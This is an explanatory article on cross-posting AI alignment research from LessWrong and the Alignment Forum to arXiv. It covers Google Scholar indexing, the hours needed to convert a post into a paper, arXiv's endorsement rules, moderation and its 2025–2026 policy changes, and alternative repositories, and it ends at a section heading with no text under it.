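# Cross-posting Alignment Forum research to arXiv

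## The advice, and how academics find and cite research

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Much of this research first appears on two discussion sites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which other machine-learning academics may never visit. Cross-posting means publishing the same work, in either order, as a forum post and as a preprint (a paper made public before, or without, peer review) on the repository arXiv. People who recommend it hope that academics will then find and cite the work.

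### The three sites

LessWrong is a public discussion site where alignment is one of many subjects. It began as a community blog about human rationality. According to the EA Forum, a sister site for the effective altruism movement, it grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog launched in 2006 with Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky as its main authors. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in March 2009 and first filled it with his posts from that blog.

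The Alignment Forum is a smaller site for technical alignment research. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018), it opened in October 2018 and replaced the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, which the institute had built. Membership is hard to get. The AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021) puts the number of members at only 50 to 100. Members can post without review and promote other people's LessWrong posts to the forum. Anyone else can submit a post and wait up to three days for a decision, while the post is already live on LessWrong. Everything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong because the two sites share a database.

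arXiv is a free online repository of research papers, most of them not yet peer reviewed. Each paper sits in one or more categories, such as cs.LG for machine learning or cs.CY for computers and society. Moderators, most of them unpaid, check a submission's type, form, topic and scholarly interest, which is a much lighter test than peer review, and a newcomer may also need an endorsement from an established author.

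The Alignment Forum's founders wrote, in a passage reproduced in the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry, that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a journal or a conference. They chose an online forum because they expected it to provide faster and more thorough review by peers, and they hoped it would also become the field's archive and library. But people outside the field look for research in other catalogues, and the advice to cross-post is meant to get the forum's research into those.

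### Brauner's five benefits

The best-known version of the advice is "Your posts should be on arXiv", which the researcher Jan Brauner published on LessWrong in August 2022. Brauner listed three large benefits and two smaller ones.

Academics can find arXiv preprints by searching for their subject on Google Scholar, a search engine for academic writing that also counts citations. Alignment Forum posts appear there inconsistently.

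Some readers come across preprints without searching for them. They follow new arXiv papers through newsletters or arXiv Sanity, a website for sifting recent submissions, where preprints can appear without any effort from their authors. Commenters under Brauner's post also mentioned a Reddit page and a Twitter account that shared safety-related arXiv papers. One commenter was starting a weekly list on LessWrong of arXiv papers that matter for alignment, so a preprint could also reach the forum's own readers.

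A preprint can also collect citations, which Google and Google Scholar display beside it in their results. Brauner describes a loop here: a reader who sees that others have cited a paper is more likely to open it, some of the people who open it go on to cite it, and the higher count draws in the next reader. Ranking adds a second loop that Brauner leaves out. According to Google Scholar's *Publisher Support* page, the number of citations is an important part of what determines a work's rank, so a cited paper also climbs to where more people will see it. Scholar groups the versions of a work and pools their citations, which means that an author who later publishes the preprint at a conference keeps the count. (Brauner thinks a conference paper brings even more readers and citations than a preprint, for a lot more work.)

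Both loops multiply existing interest, so a preprint that nobody has cited gets no help from either. Its first citation has to come from someone who found it another way. Citation records can show how often that happens to cross-posted work.

Brauner is less sure that posting to arXiv protects an author's credit for an idea. The worry is that someone could build a little on a forum post and then claim the whole idea, on the grounds that forum posts don't count as publications. Forum posts have dates just as arXiv papers do, so any extra protection would have to come from academic custom. Researchers expect each other to cite earlier papers, and a reviewer checking whether an idea is new will look where papers are kept. Brauner gives no case of an author losing credit this way.

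The last benefit is a more respectable reference. Brauner argues that people writing for a machine-learning conference or writing a Wikipedia article on alignment gain credibility by citing an arXiv paper instead of a LessWrong post. Most arXiv papers haven't passed peer review either, so the difference lies mainly in what academics are used to seeing in a list of references. It still matters to people who have to cite this research. One student, working on a dissertation about AI and law, asked LessWrong users how to justify citing the site at all, and one reply came from someone who had just cited it as a blog. Another commenter wanted to share alignment work without seeming to belong to a "somewhat weird group". The argument is weaker for Wikipedia, because its sourcing guideline usually treats preprints as self-published, much as it treats blogs.

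### What a citation index needs from a page

Three of the five benefits (search, citations and, to a degree, respectability) depend on how a citation index works. Google Scholar uses programs called crawlers to fetch web pages, then programs called parsers to pick out the details a reference would contain. Its *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters* set out what both need.

Google Scholar's parser looks for a title, the full name of at least the first author, and a year of publication. A website can supply these as tags in the page's code, such as `citation_title`, `citation_author` and `citation_publication_date`. If any of the three is missing, Scholar ignores the others and guesses from the layout, taking the largest text at the top as the title and the slightly smaller text next to it as the authors.

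Each paper also needs its own URL, which must show the abstract or full text without making readers log in, dismiss a pop-up, or scroll to see the whole abstract. The URL has to keep working, because crawlers revisit pages from time to time, and a page they can't fetch may drop out of the index.

Scholar uses these details to make a record of the work. It also parses the reference lists of other papers and tries to match each entry to a record, and every match adds one citation. Mistakes in the record or the reference can prevent a match. If a forum page gives the author's username and the citing paper gives a real name, the software has less information to match. A reference list needs a heading such as "References", followed by numbered entries in a standard format without commentary. Forum authors usually cite by linking a few words in a sentence, so even a post that Scholar has indexed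 will probably add nothing to the citation counts of the works it discusses.

According to the web guide *Accurate bibliographic metadata and google scholar*, Google Scholar treats very similar texts at different addresses as a single work, so a preprint that closely follows its forum post could share one record with it. A thoroughly rewritten paper might get a separate record, and citations to the post would then not count toward the paper.

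An author who only wants a paper to be searchable in Google Scholar doesn't need arXiv. According to Google Scholar, individual authors can put a PDF on their own website, with the title in large type, the authors' names on the line below and a bibliography at the end, and Scholar's crawlers should normally find it within several weeks. arXiv adds the audience that follows its listings and a name that academics recognise.

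### What the forums offer

If the requirements are so modest, the forums could meet them directly and save authors the trouble of cross-posting. A LessWrong user raised this idea in January 2023, in a thread on the citability of the two forums. The user wanted each post to come with a ready-made reference, as each page already did on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians.

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside neural networks), split the request into two parts. Producing a reference in BibTeX, the format LaTeX users keep their references in, is easy because an author can type one by hand. Nanda thought the hard part was getting Google Scholar to crawl the page, so that everything that relies on citation counts works, and that the ready-made reference would be much less useful without this.

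The pseudonymous essayist Gwern replied that the hard part was a handful of tags. Gwern had copied them from the physicist Michael Nielsen's websites, which already appeared in Scholar, and the tags eventually got gwern.net indexed too. They give the title, author, publication date and full-text address, and mark the text as free to read. Gwern didn't know which tags were necessary, and still sometimes merged duplicate records by hand.

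That is one person's site, and the result may not carry over to a forum. Scholar's guidelines require a website to consist primarily of scholarly articles, and they exclude news, magazine pieces, book reviews and editorials. The Alignment Forum has a fair claim to meet that standard, but LessWrong's claim is weaker because it hosts so much else. Slattery (2022), in *Google Scholar is now listing (some) EA Forum posts*, noticed that Scholar had begun returning posts from the EA Forum, many under the wrong titles. JP Addison, a developer of the forum, considered adding the tags but worried that Google would treat the site as a spammer because most of its writing isn't academic. A search-optimisation specialist in the thread was over 90 per cent confident that Google would just ignore whatever wasn't scholarly, but couldn't point to any documentation for this.

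Google Scholar does index some forum posts, but too haphazardly for authors to rely on. In the same thread, one participant said that Alignment Forum posts had been visible there for some time, and another suggested that this was because academics had cited forum posts and Google had followed the references. A search limited to the EA Forum's address returned about 48 results, though Google warns that such counts are a poor guide to coverage.

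Progress since then has been slow. In 2022 a LessWrong developer had nearly finished a feature to export posts as academic-looking PDFs, but hit an obstacle and shelved it. Later, a user again asked for a citation tool and partly blamed its absence for policy reports neglecting forum research. Someone on the development side replied that they would review and accept the feature if a volunteer wrote the code. Another commenter thought a reference with the title, link and authors would be enough, but found it awkward that authors are sometimes listed by username.

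LessWrong's 2026 documentation for AI agents and other software describes plain-text versions of most pages, a search function and a fixed ID for each post. It doesn't mention citation export, Google Scholar tags or DOIs, the permanent identifiers that keep references working when a work's web address changes. An author can check for the tags by searching a post's source code for `citation_title`. The post ID is stable as long as LessWrong keeps its present system, whereas arXiv gives every paper a permanent number and a DOI. Zenodo, a general research archive, also issues DOIs for deposited copies, and a commenter on the EA Forum has recommended it to authors who want to avoid journals.

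### Whether web search is enough

One commenter under Brauner's post doubted that cross-posting to arXiv mattered except for status. The commenter said that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum already come up first in web searches for AI safety topics, so a second copy on arXiv adds nothing. A PDF is also harder to search and browse than a web page. On the EA Forum in 2023, another commenter argued that even academics mostly use ordinary Google, and that a high-effort forum post probably gets ten times as many readers as an academic paper that takes the same effort.

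The convenience point is sound, but it is an argument against replacing the post with a PDF, and cross-posting keeps the original post. The claim about search habits is harder to accept. An academic in the 2023 discussion reported using ordinary Google for the basics of a subject and Google Scholar for serious research in an established field, then following citations from the results. Someone who searches this way can miss a forum post both in the search results and in the citations.

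A former research consultant, who had prepared evidence summaries for decision makers in industry and government, commented on Brauner's post that anything outside Google Scholar and the publication repositories was "almost always excluded". Ranking high in a web search therefore wouldn't help a post get into such a summary.

All of this is testimony from forum users, and nobody in these threads had measured how academics search. It does suggest that the objection holds for some readers. Someone who already knows the field's vocabulary will find the post with any search engine, and so will an AI assistant reading the plain-text pages that LessWrong now provides. Cross-posting could add readers who search scholarly indexes, follow citations or use a formal search protocol.

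Brauner's post says that most LessWrong posts should not be on arXiv, and that the bar for submitting there should be higher than for posting on either forum. The best candidates are research contributions meant for a wider audience than LessWrong's readers. Brauner's examples include Joe Carlsmith's report on existential risk from power-seeking AI, which reached arXiv more than a year after it first appeared, and Richard Ngo's "AGI safety from first principles", which was not on arXiv when Brauner wrote the post. Ajeya Cotra's essay arguing that the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to an AI takeover was one of Brauner's favourite posts, but Brauner suggested publishing it in a magazine such as *MIT Technology Review*.

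## Turning a forum post into a paper

Brauner wrote that getting a post ready for arXiv can be as easy as saving it as a PDF, and that submitting it takes less than an hour if all goes well. Raymond Arnold, another forum member, later called the claim about saving a PDF "basically false in practice". People who counted or estimated their hours often spent a hundred or more. Most of these figures come from David Manheim, who has helped turn several forum posts into arXiv papers. His remarks about the work appear in *All of Davidmanheim's Comments + Replies* on the Alignment Forum.

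### Choosing the post

A forum post can be a stray result or some loosely connected thoughts, but a paper needs a point. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025), Neel Nanda advises authors to compress their research into one to three specific claims and cut the rest or move it to an appendix, because readers rarely remember more than a few sentences. A post is a reasonable candidate for a paper if its author can write down those claims and would be comfortable defending the evidence for them. Nanda's experience is mostly with interpretability papers, where the evidence comes from experiments. Many alignment posts contain only arguments, but their authors can still try to write down the claims.

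Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher, suggested a cruder test in the comments on Brauner's post. If a post took less than 300 hours of work, it probably shouldn't go on arXiv. He wanted to keep people from filling the site with half-formed thoughts and annoying its moderators. A longer project can still be weak, and he warned that a person's first research project usually won't be good enough.

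Manheim strongly agreed that the best forum work belongs on arXiv and gave three examples, but two of them began as posts that took less than 300 hours. Scott Garrabrant's post on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people aim for it, became the paper "Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law". Manheim thought the post had taken significantly less than 300 hours of specific work. Issa Rice guessed that writing the other post, on why people work on agent foundations (the theoretical study of how agents reason and make decisions), took less than 20 hours. Manheim co-wrote the paper based on it, and even with all the later work, the total is at most about 170 hours.

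Those figures leave out much of the thinking behind the posts. Garrabrant and Manheim had discussed Goodhart's law at length before the post existed, and Rice did most of the reading for the other post while working on a separate project. An author who counts such earlier work might pass Hendrycks's test with a post written in a weekend. The number is therefore a poor cutoff, but it's a useful warning that a short post worth converting usually has a lot of earlier work behind it.

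Manheim regrets one arXiv paper, on "dynamic safety envelopes", which never appeared on the forum. Manheim now considers it poorly researched, and hadn't realised at the time that work by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and others had already superseded it. A better search of earlier work might have revealed this.

### Adding related work and references

Forum authors can link to a few earlier posts and assume that readers have followed the discussion. In a paper, they have to explain what earlier researchers found and which part of their own work is new. Nanda says this took care in a study of a neural network that plays the board game Othello. An earlier paper had used non-linear probes, small models that read information out of a network's internal activity, to show that the network keeps track of the board. Nanda found that simpler, linear probes could also read the board from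 that activity, and had to claim credit only for that finding.

Reviewing prior work can improve the research, or end the project if someone has already done it. Manheim argues that you can easily feel you are making progress on work that peer reviewers would quickly dismiss as a duplicate of something you hadn't read. Some citations are only etiquette, though. Nanda finds it annoying that authors must cite the first appearance of an idea even when a later version is much clearer, and that people can take offence if a paper doesn't cite them.

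Turning the post's links into a numbered reference list is clerical work.

### Rewriting for outsiders

Nanda warns that readers have less context than authors think. A forum regular may know what "inner alignment" means, but most machine-learning academics would need a definition.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019), a well-known alignment paper, shows how to introduce new terms to machine-learning researchers. It starts with a fact they all know, that people specify an objective for training instead of setting each of a model's parameters by hand. It then builds up to its own term, "mesa-optimizer", for a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. Inner alignment is then the problem of getting that objective to match the one used in training.

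The paper ends with a glossary, which Filan (2021) remarked was unusual in a machine-learning paper when interviewing Evan Hubinger on the podcast AXRP. Hubinger replied that the group had worked hard on it because they were introducing so many terms and other people might come to use them differently.

Rewriting can also change the ideas. Manheim disagreed with parts of Garrabrant's post on Goodhart's law and extended it to address them, so the post and the paper define "adversarial Goodhart" differently. In a later discussion, Manheim had to specify that the paper's definition applied. The change may well have improved the taxonomy, but someone who reads the post and cites the paper can get the definition wrong.

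For an experimental post, the author should also recheck the results. Nanda recommends doing this before writing, for at least three-quarters of the experiments worth mentioning and ideally all of them. He also recommends rebuilding the critical ones in a different way where possible. The paper then needs enough technical detail for someone else to repeat the work. This extra work could easily take longer than the writing. Manheim's three examples are mainly conceptual, so the hours spent on them are of little use for estimating how long it would take.

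### Figures and typesetting

Nanda suggests splitting writing time about equally among the abstract, the introduction, the figures, and everything else, because each gets about the same total attention when you multiply the number of readers by the time each reader spends. Many people glance at a figure, but few read the methods closely. A screenshot that looked fine in a post may therefore need redrawing.

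Typesetting usually means moving the text into LaTeX, turning links into references and fitting images and tables to the page. Hendrycks recommends the standard format of a large machine-learning conference such as NeurIPS or ICML. arXiv prefers LaTeX but accepts other formats. One commenter made a Word document look like a LaTeX paper, printed it to PDF and had no trouble getting it accepted.

Rice and Manheim used LaTeX for their paper. Manheim later said that writing more, making the figures and adding citations were all "substantive valuable additions", but that changing to a more scholarly style and struggling with LaTeX margins and TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams in LaTeX, added nothing of substance. The useful work took a lot of the time, though Manheim didn't say exactly how much.

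### What conversion costs

Rice is the only one of these authors who reported keeping a log. The other figures are estimates made afterwards.

| Paper | Work on the original | Extra work for arXiv |
|---|---|---|
| Rice and Manheim on agent foundations | Under 20 hours of writing | 89 hours logged by Rice, plus 20 to 60 by Manheim |
| "Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" | Under 300 hours of specific work, plus about 50 of comments and discussion | About 100 hours, shared among several people |
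| MTAIR report | 1,000 to 3,000 hours for the whole project | A few dozen hours of editing, for a couple of thousand dollars |

The agent foundations paper took 109 to 149 hours of extra work, more than five times as long as Rice spent writing the post. At the other extreme, if "a few dozen" hours means about 36, conversion added between 1.2 and 3.6 per cent to the work on MTAIR, a project to model the risks from advanced AI.

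The two ratios exaggerate the difference because they cover different work. Rice's 20 hours include only the writing, and much of the thinking behind the post happened during MTAIR. The MTAIR total includes all of the research. The MTAIR team also changed the text less. An editor compiled a series of posts into a report without moving it to LaTeX, and the diagrams stayed as screenshots. A full rewrite took roughly 100 to 150 hours, and an edited compilation took a few dozen. Authors can probably plan better with those numbers than with a percentage, because even a short post needs an introduction, a literature review and references.

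Authors should probably add a margin to their own estimates too. Before seeing Rice's log, Manheim guessed that the agent foundations paper took about 100 hours beyond the post, and was surprised that the total was closer to 150. Nobody reported a log for the Goodhart paper, so the 100-hour estimate for it could be off by a similar amount.

Another forum member, who argued that blog posts take "absurdly less time" than academic publication, still thought an arXiv preprint could be a great choice because it avoids peer review. Manheim thinks authors tend to convert too few posts because they do the work, while most of the benefit goes to people who can then find and build on the research. That mismatch is a reason for funders to pay for conversions, but a busy author may still not have a hundred hours to spare. Manheim would especially like people who have never published anything to go through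 the process at least once.

### Writing both versions together

Many people in alignment know *Risks from Learned Optimization* from the forum, but its authors describe the paper as coming first. On the index page for the forum series, dated 31 May 2019, Hubinger calls it "a sequence version of the paper", with each post matching one section. The first post also opens with a note that the series is based on the paper. The paper went on arXiv in June, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's page for it offers it on arXiv, the Alignment Forum and LessWrong.

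So the two versions were published at nearly the same time, and this case can't be used to estimate how much work a later conversion takes. It is less clear which version the group drafted first. In the opening note, the group thanks 14 people by name for feedback on earlier versions of the series, which suggests that the posts went through their own drafts before publication.

An author who plans a paper from the start can define the terms and collect the references while the work is fresh, and forum readers still get a version in manageable parts. Manheim similarly argues that people publish sub-par ordinary posts, and that clearer writing would make them much easier to turn into academic papers. But the extra care with definitions and references would mostly be wasted on a post that never becomes a paper.

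### Cutting the cost

Most of the time-saving ideas in the comments on Brauner's post were about typesetting. One user, who wanted to read posts on paper, had written a short Python script that downloads a LessWrong post and converts it to a PDF with Pandoc, a document converter. The export feature that a LessWrong developer shelved would also have used Pandoc, followed by some tidying by hand. Several people asked for the editable LaTeX file as well as the PDF, one of them because the academic version would need very different wording. Hendrycks doubted that automatic export would be enough to get a paper through moderation.

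Nanda was paying someone about $200 to put a post into LaTeX, but arXiv rejected even the typeset version. The post was about grokking, in which a neural network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training data. Another author hired someone to write conversion scripts for a series of posts, using Typst, a newer typesetting system.

A central service could turn posts into papers so that authors don't each have to arrange it themselves. One commenter proposed paying someone to contact authors, convert and edit their posts, and publish the results. Another hoped that authors wouldn't have to do anything, because even small inconveniences put people off. Others replied that authors should at least approve the idea. One wasn't sure but suggested that arXiv might be suspicious of an account that submits many other people's papers.

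The larger problem for such a service is deciding how much of the job to take on. It could typeset a finished text for something like Nanda's $200, but a proper rewrite would cost far more. If the MTAIR project paid $2,000 for 36 hours of editing, the rate was about $55 an hour, and at that rate the extra work on the agent foundations paper would cost between $6,000 and $8,000. The editor would still need the author's help to explain how the work differs from earlier research.

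AI writing tools now cover much more of the process than the export scripts did. *Comprehensive ML Paper Writing Guide* (max-andr, 2026) combines advice from Nanda and three other researchers into an instruction file that Claude can follow when writing or polishing a paper. Nous Research's *Research Paper Writing* documents similar instructions for an AI agent, covering everything from an idea or existing code to submission. It includes theory and position papers, which are closer to many forum posts than experimental papers are. The agent can also convert a paper from one conference's format to another's.

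Publishers may also take over some of this work. Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, managing editors of a planned alignment research journal, wrote in *An Alignment Journal* that they hoped to use language models to flag checkable errors and prepare papers in several formats. They want work that deserves closer scrutiny than a blog post gets but doesn't suit a machine-learning conference. Much conceptual alignment research fits that description.

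Researchers disagree about how much of the writing to hand over to language models. *Writing Advice for Fledging Machine Learning Researchers* recommends using them only for proofreading, because having one write a draft is like letting a personal trainer lift the weights for you. Nanda recommends them for a quick literature search but says that reading the literature yourself is much better. Nanda also reports often understanding an idea properly only after writing it up, so an author who delegates the draft could lose that benefit.

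Manheim's verdict suggests how to divide the work. The margins, the TikZ code and the scholarly tone took time without improving the paper, so an author loses little by giving them to an AI model. The new arguments and the comparison with earlier research need the author's attention, and arXiv now penalises people who submit AI-written text without checking it. Rice logged those 89 hours before the current tools existed, so a similar conversion would probably take less time today, but the savings should be largest on the parts that mattered least to the research.

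## Getting a paper accepted by arXiv

To post a paper on arXiv, an author has to register, usually find an endorser, choose a category and wait for moderators to approve the paper. arXiv tightened several of these steps between October 2025 and October 2026, so some of the advice under Brauner's 2022 post no longer works.

### Account and files

Only registered authors can submit, and arXiv expects them to do it themselves. According to its *Submission Guidelines*, authors who use LaTeX have to upload the source files, because arXiv doesn't accept a PDF made from them. It also refuses scans and papers with missing figures, even if the paper links to them. An interactive diagram in a forum post therefore needs a static version.

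The submission system compiles the files and shows a preview, and the author adds the title and abstract. David Holmes, a mathematician with 28 papers on arXiv, commented under Brauner's post that the whole process usually took less than 15 minutes. Newcomers have an extra step. If a paper arrives by 14:00 US Eastern time on a weekday and nothing holds it up, arXiv generally makes it public at 20:00.

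### Endorsement

arXiv uses endorsement to check that a new submitter belongs to the scientific community. An endorser must have written a certain number of arXiv papers in the same subject area, counting only those submitted between three months and five years ago. The number varies by area, but arXiv sets it so that most active researchers qualify after a few years.

An endorser should know the newcomer or look at the paper, and check that it suits the subject area. They don't have to read it closely or confirm that it is correct. But arXiv asks them to refuse anyone who doesn't know the basic facts of the field, and any work entirely disconnected from current research. A paper that cites only forum posts could look disconnected even if it isn't.

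Brauner advised first-time authors to use an academic email address, since that was often enough to avoid the endorsement step. arXiv stopped accepting an institutional address as sufficient on its own on 21 January 2026, though its general help on endorsement still described the old rule in April. According to its *Math Endorsement* page, mathematicians need both an institutional address and a claimed paper for automatic endorsement. A claimed paper is one that a co-author submitted and the author later linked to their own account. Computer scientists probably face much the same requirements. Authors who don't meet them need a personal endorsement, and arXiv told one independent researcher who asked for an accommodation that it couldn't make exceptions.

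To get an endorsement, the author starts a submission and receives an email to forward to a possible endorser. Each abstract page on arXiv has a link that shows which of the paper's authors can endorse, so the obvious people to ask are researchers the new paper cites. arXiv considers it inappropriate to email large numbers of them at once. Researchers may also be wary of requests from strangers. Martin Monperrus, who receives many requests and blames generative AI for the recent increase, published an *ArXiv Endorsement Protocol* with three checks for strangers. The first is a verified LinkedIn profile, which would exclude a forum author who wants to stay pseudonymous.

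Submission is easier if a co-author who can already submit in the category uploads the paper, because only the submitter needs an endorsement. An author new to the category can claim the paper afterwards.

arXiv's rules restrict how the conversion services that forum users have proposed could submit papers. arXiv tells endorsers to endorse only people submitting their own work, not third parties or proxies. Its *Third party submission* rules do allow trusted proxies, but the examples are mostly journals, conference systems and a French national archive. An assistant may submit through the author's own account, though arXiv discourages it. A conversion service would do better to give the author the finished files to upload.

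### Choosing a category

Hendrycks recommended cs.CY (computers and society) for most conceptual and philosophical work. Technical work on deep learning belongs in cs.LG (machine learning), cs.CV (computer vision) or cs.CL (language), and the statistics category stat.ML suits a more theoretical audience. He warned against putting a technical paper only in cs.AI (artificial intelligence).

That warning is more relevant now, because submissions to cs.AI grew more than sixfold in the two years to September 2026 (Avasthi, 2026). A paper posted only there appears alongside far more others than before.

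An author can also cross-list a paper, which means adding it to other categories so that it appears in their announcements too. Holmes advised doing this sparingly because moderators from every chosen category have input on the submission. Moderators can also remove a cross-listing or move the paper to a different category.

### What moderators accept

arXiv's moderators are volunteers with advanced degrees in their subjects. They look for original and substantive research in a scholarly format, written in a fairly neutral tone, and they don't give feedback. Greg Morrisett of Cornell University, which housed arXiv until July 2026, put the standard more loosely in an interview with FQxI, a physics research organisation. Morrisett said that arXiv would probably accept anything that "looks and smells like a scientific paper".

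Language models have made that standard much easier to fake. Data & Society, a research institute, reported that arXiv's rejection rate was low and stable but has climbed sharply since 2023, and that the surge in submissions comes mainly from new authors. A forum author submitting for the first time belongs to that group, even if the paper is good.

Under arXiv's *Policies for specific content types*, moderators typically refuse opinion pieces, proposals for future research, workshop summaries and very short work. This rules out many good forum posts. A research agenda is a proposal for future research, and a post that explains someone else's result has nothing new to report. (Even lecture notes need novel results.)

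arXiv accepts comments on papers it hosts, a little-known option that suits posts criticising one of those papers. A comment doesn't have to stand alone as a complete article. The author must put the original paper's arXiv number in the title or the comments field, and can submit only one comment on each paper. The other moderation rules still apply.

Arguments without new results became much harder to post in October 2025. The computer science section now considers review articles and position papers, which 404 Media likened to opinion pieces, only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them. According to The Decoder, arXiv had never officially accepted either type, but moderators used to allow some at their discretion. Then AI made them easy to mass-produce, and arXiv complained that many of the reviews were little more than annotated bibliographies.

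Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, worried that the rule would hurt early-career researchers most. The rule is also awkward for alignment, where much influential writing consists of arguments about systems that don't exist yet. cs.CY is part of the computer science section, so following Hendrycks's advice on where to put conceptual work doesn't avoid the rule. A paper that offers a new taxonomy or a formal result has a better claim to be research, but the moderators decide. Manheim's conceptual papers all reached arXiv before the change, so they are weak evidence that similar papers would be accepted now.

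### The forum posts that arXiv rejected

Brauner and several others expected arXiv to accept Nanda's grokking analysis, an experimental study. Nanda first submitted a PDF printed straight from the forum page, which the moderators rejected as a "Blog post", a type of content arXiv doesn't accept. Hendrycks thought the formatting was largely to blame, since Thomas Dietterich, an arXiv moderator, had apparently liked the content. But arXiv then rejected a LaTeX version too, without giving a reason.

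The research eventually appeared on arXiv in January 2023 as "Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability", by Nanda and four co-authors, and the machine-learning conference ICLR published it that year. So arXiv had no lasting objection to the subject. It's hard to tell why arXiv accepted this version, because the text and the list of authors had both changed, and a different moderator may have handled it.

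Steven Byrnes turned a book-length series introducing the safety of brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence that works on similar principles to the human brain) into a PDF and submitted it to arXiv, which rejected it without explanation. Byrnes put it on the Open Science Framework (OSF) instead. Byrnes was reluctant to guess why arXiv rejected it but listed some possible reasons: a single-column layout that wasn't LaTeX, a casual tone with some funny pictures, and content that was interdisciplinary in an unusual way and had little mathematics.

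One commenter under Brauner's post claimed that arXiv had previously blocked AI safety work, that its moderators "especially hate" independent researchers without a PhD or a good affiliation, and that it was easier to publish in a second-tier journal. Manheim, however, had posted papers to arXiv without an affiliation and, as far as he remembered, without mentioning a PhD, including one on dynamic safety envelopes that he now regrets. He guessed that anything about alignment with more than 25 votes on the Alignment Forum, or 100 on LessWrong, would probably be safe.

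Nanda's rejection suggests that popularity on the forum does little to prevent rejection by arXiv. ArXiv hosts many alignment papers, including several of Brauner's examples, which doesn't fit the claim that it is outright hostile to the field. A simpler explanation is that moderators have little time and quickly reject anything that resembles a blog post. Holmes had no problems with 28 submissions, but none were in computer science.

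### The ban for unchecked AI text

404 Media reported that in May 2026 Dietterich, by then chair of arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors who submit AI-generated text without checking it. After the ban, arXiv will take their papers only if a reputable peer-reviewed venue has already accepted them. That requirement could matter more than the ban to an author who posts mostly on a forum.

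arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told the CERN Courier (2026) that the penalty requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". This includes invented references and stray remarks from the model, such as a note to fill in the real numbers. Dietterich said, in comments reposted by Techyes, that a moderator must document the problem, the section chair must confirm it, and authors can appeal. The penalty applies to everyone listed on the paper, and arXiv's leadership confirmed to Timmer (2026), a journalist at Ars Technica, that it is official policy. Research integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale.

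arXiv still allows authors to use AI, but they have to report any significant use and take responsibility for the result. In a converted forum post, the riskiest part is probably the bibliography, and an author who asks a model to supply the references should open every one.

### Two submissions a month

On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) called the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, which generated almost 9,000 support tickets. It had received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 9,869 in September 2016.

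The cap covers all categories together, and rejected papers count towards it. It applies to the person who submits, so a paper doesn't count towards its other authors' caps, as theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of a social network for mathematicians, noted in summarising the terms. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around the cap by taking turns to submit. The cap doesn't cover revised versions of existing papers, which arXiv limits separately, to one a week after the fifth version. An older limit of three active submissions at any time also applies.

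Dietterich defended the cap on grounds of fairness, saying in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) that a small share of authors were taking up so much of the moderators' time that good papers could wait for days or weeks. Avasthi objects that arXiv is now rationing science by its volunteers' spare hours, when a researcher with AI tools can go from a question to a result in days. The cap is a serious problem for people who work that fast, but few forum authors do. Converting a post can take a hundred hours, so someone doing it by hand will rarely have three papers ready in a month. Forum authors are more likely to notice the cap after a rejection, because a failed attempt uses up half the month's allowance.

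The cap hadn't reduced total submissions by the end of its first month. According to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, about 4 per cent more than in September.

### Delays, appeals and permanence

arXiv sometimes puts a submission on hold, either for a technical fault or because a moderator wants more time. Its help page *Why is my submission on Hold?* suggests checking for broken references, line numbers and text that can't be copied from the PDF. Authors can ask about a hold after 48 hours, but arXiv doesn't give regular updates on papers that are waiting for a moderator.

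Authors can appeal a moderation decision through arXiv's support portal, so the commenter who accused the moderators of hostility was wrong to say that nobody can. According to *Appealing a moderation decision*, they should attach the paper, describe its research content and explain how it fits the category. Most appeals take up to two weeks. If the appeal fails, the decision is final and the author gets no detailed feedback. In some cases arXiv won't consider an appeal until a conventional journal has accepted the paper.

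Authors grant arXiv an irrevocable licence to distribute their work and can't remove a paper once arXiv has announced it, so the paper Manheim regrets will stay in the archive. Authors can post a corrected version, but the original stays available. Forum authors who are used to quietly editing their posts should make those edits before submitting.

### An example with two posts

Suppose an author with no university affiliation has written two successful forum posts. One reports experiments on a small language model. The other argues that a popular training method will fail on more capable systems. The author has never used arXiv and has no co-authors.

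The experimental post should go first. The author rewrites it in a standard conference format, registers, and starts a submission to cs.LG. Without an institutional email address or an earlier paper, they need a personal endorsement, so they send a short email with the draft attached to a researcher whose arXiv paper they build on. After the endorsement, the paper goes to the moderators.

The second post is a position paper, and sending it to arXiv straight away would probably waste a submission. It would use up the rest of the month's allowance, and a rejection can bring closer scrutiny of the author's later papers. The author should first submit it to a journal or to a conference that reviews position papers, such as ICML, and then send it to arXiv with proof of acceptance. This could easily take most of a year. If the post contains a real result, such as a proof that the method fails under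 stated assumptions, the author could instead build a research paper around that result and cut most of the wider argument.

### Other repositories

In the meantime, the author can put the second post on OSF or Zenodo. Both give each document a DOI, and a reference to either looks more conventional than a forum link. Byrnes found that OSF "seems fine".

PhilPapers, an index of philosophy with its own archive, suits conceptual work better. The commenter who criticised arXiv's moderators recommended it for its milder moderation. It also has its own audience, though of philosophers rather than machine-learning researchers. University repositories are a good choice, but most independent authors don't have access to one.

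Papers in any of these places can still appear in Google Scholar, so the author has a reasonable chance of keeping the search and citation benefits. The author mainly loses arXiv's regular readership and familiar name.

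## Whether cross-posting reaches machine-learning academics

Citations are the most direct evidence that academics use a paper. A few cross-posted papers have many, while others had none when their author last checked. It is hard to tell how much arXiv affected either result.

### Citation records

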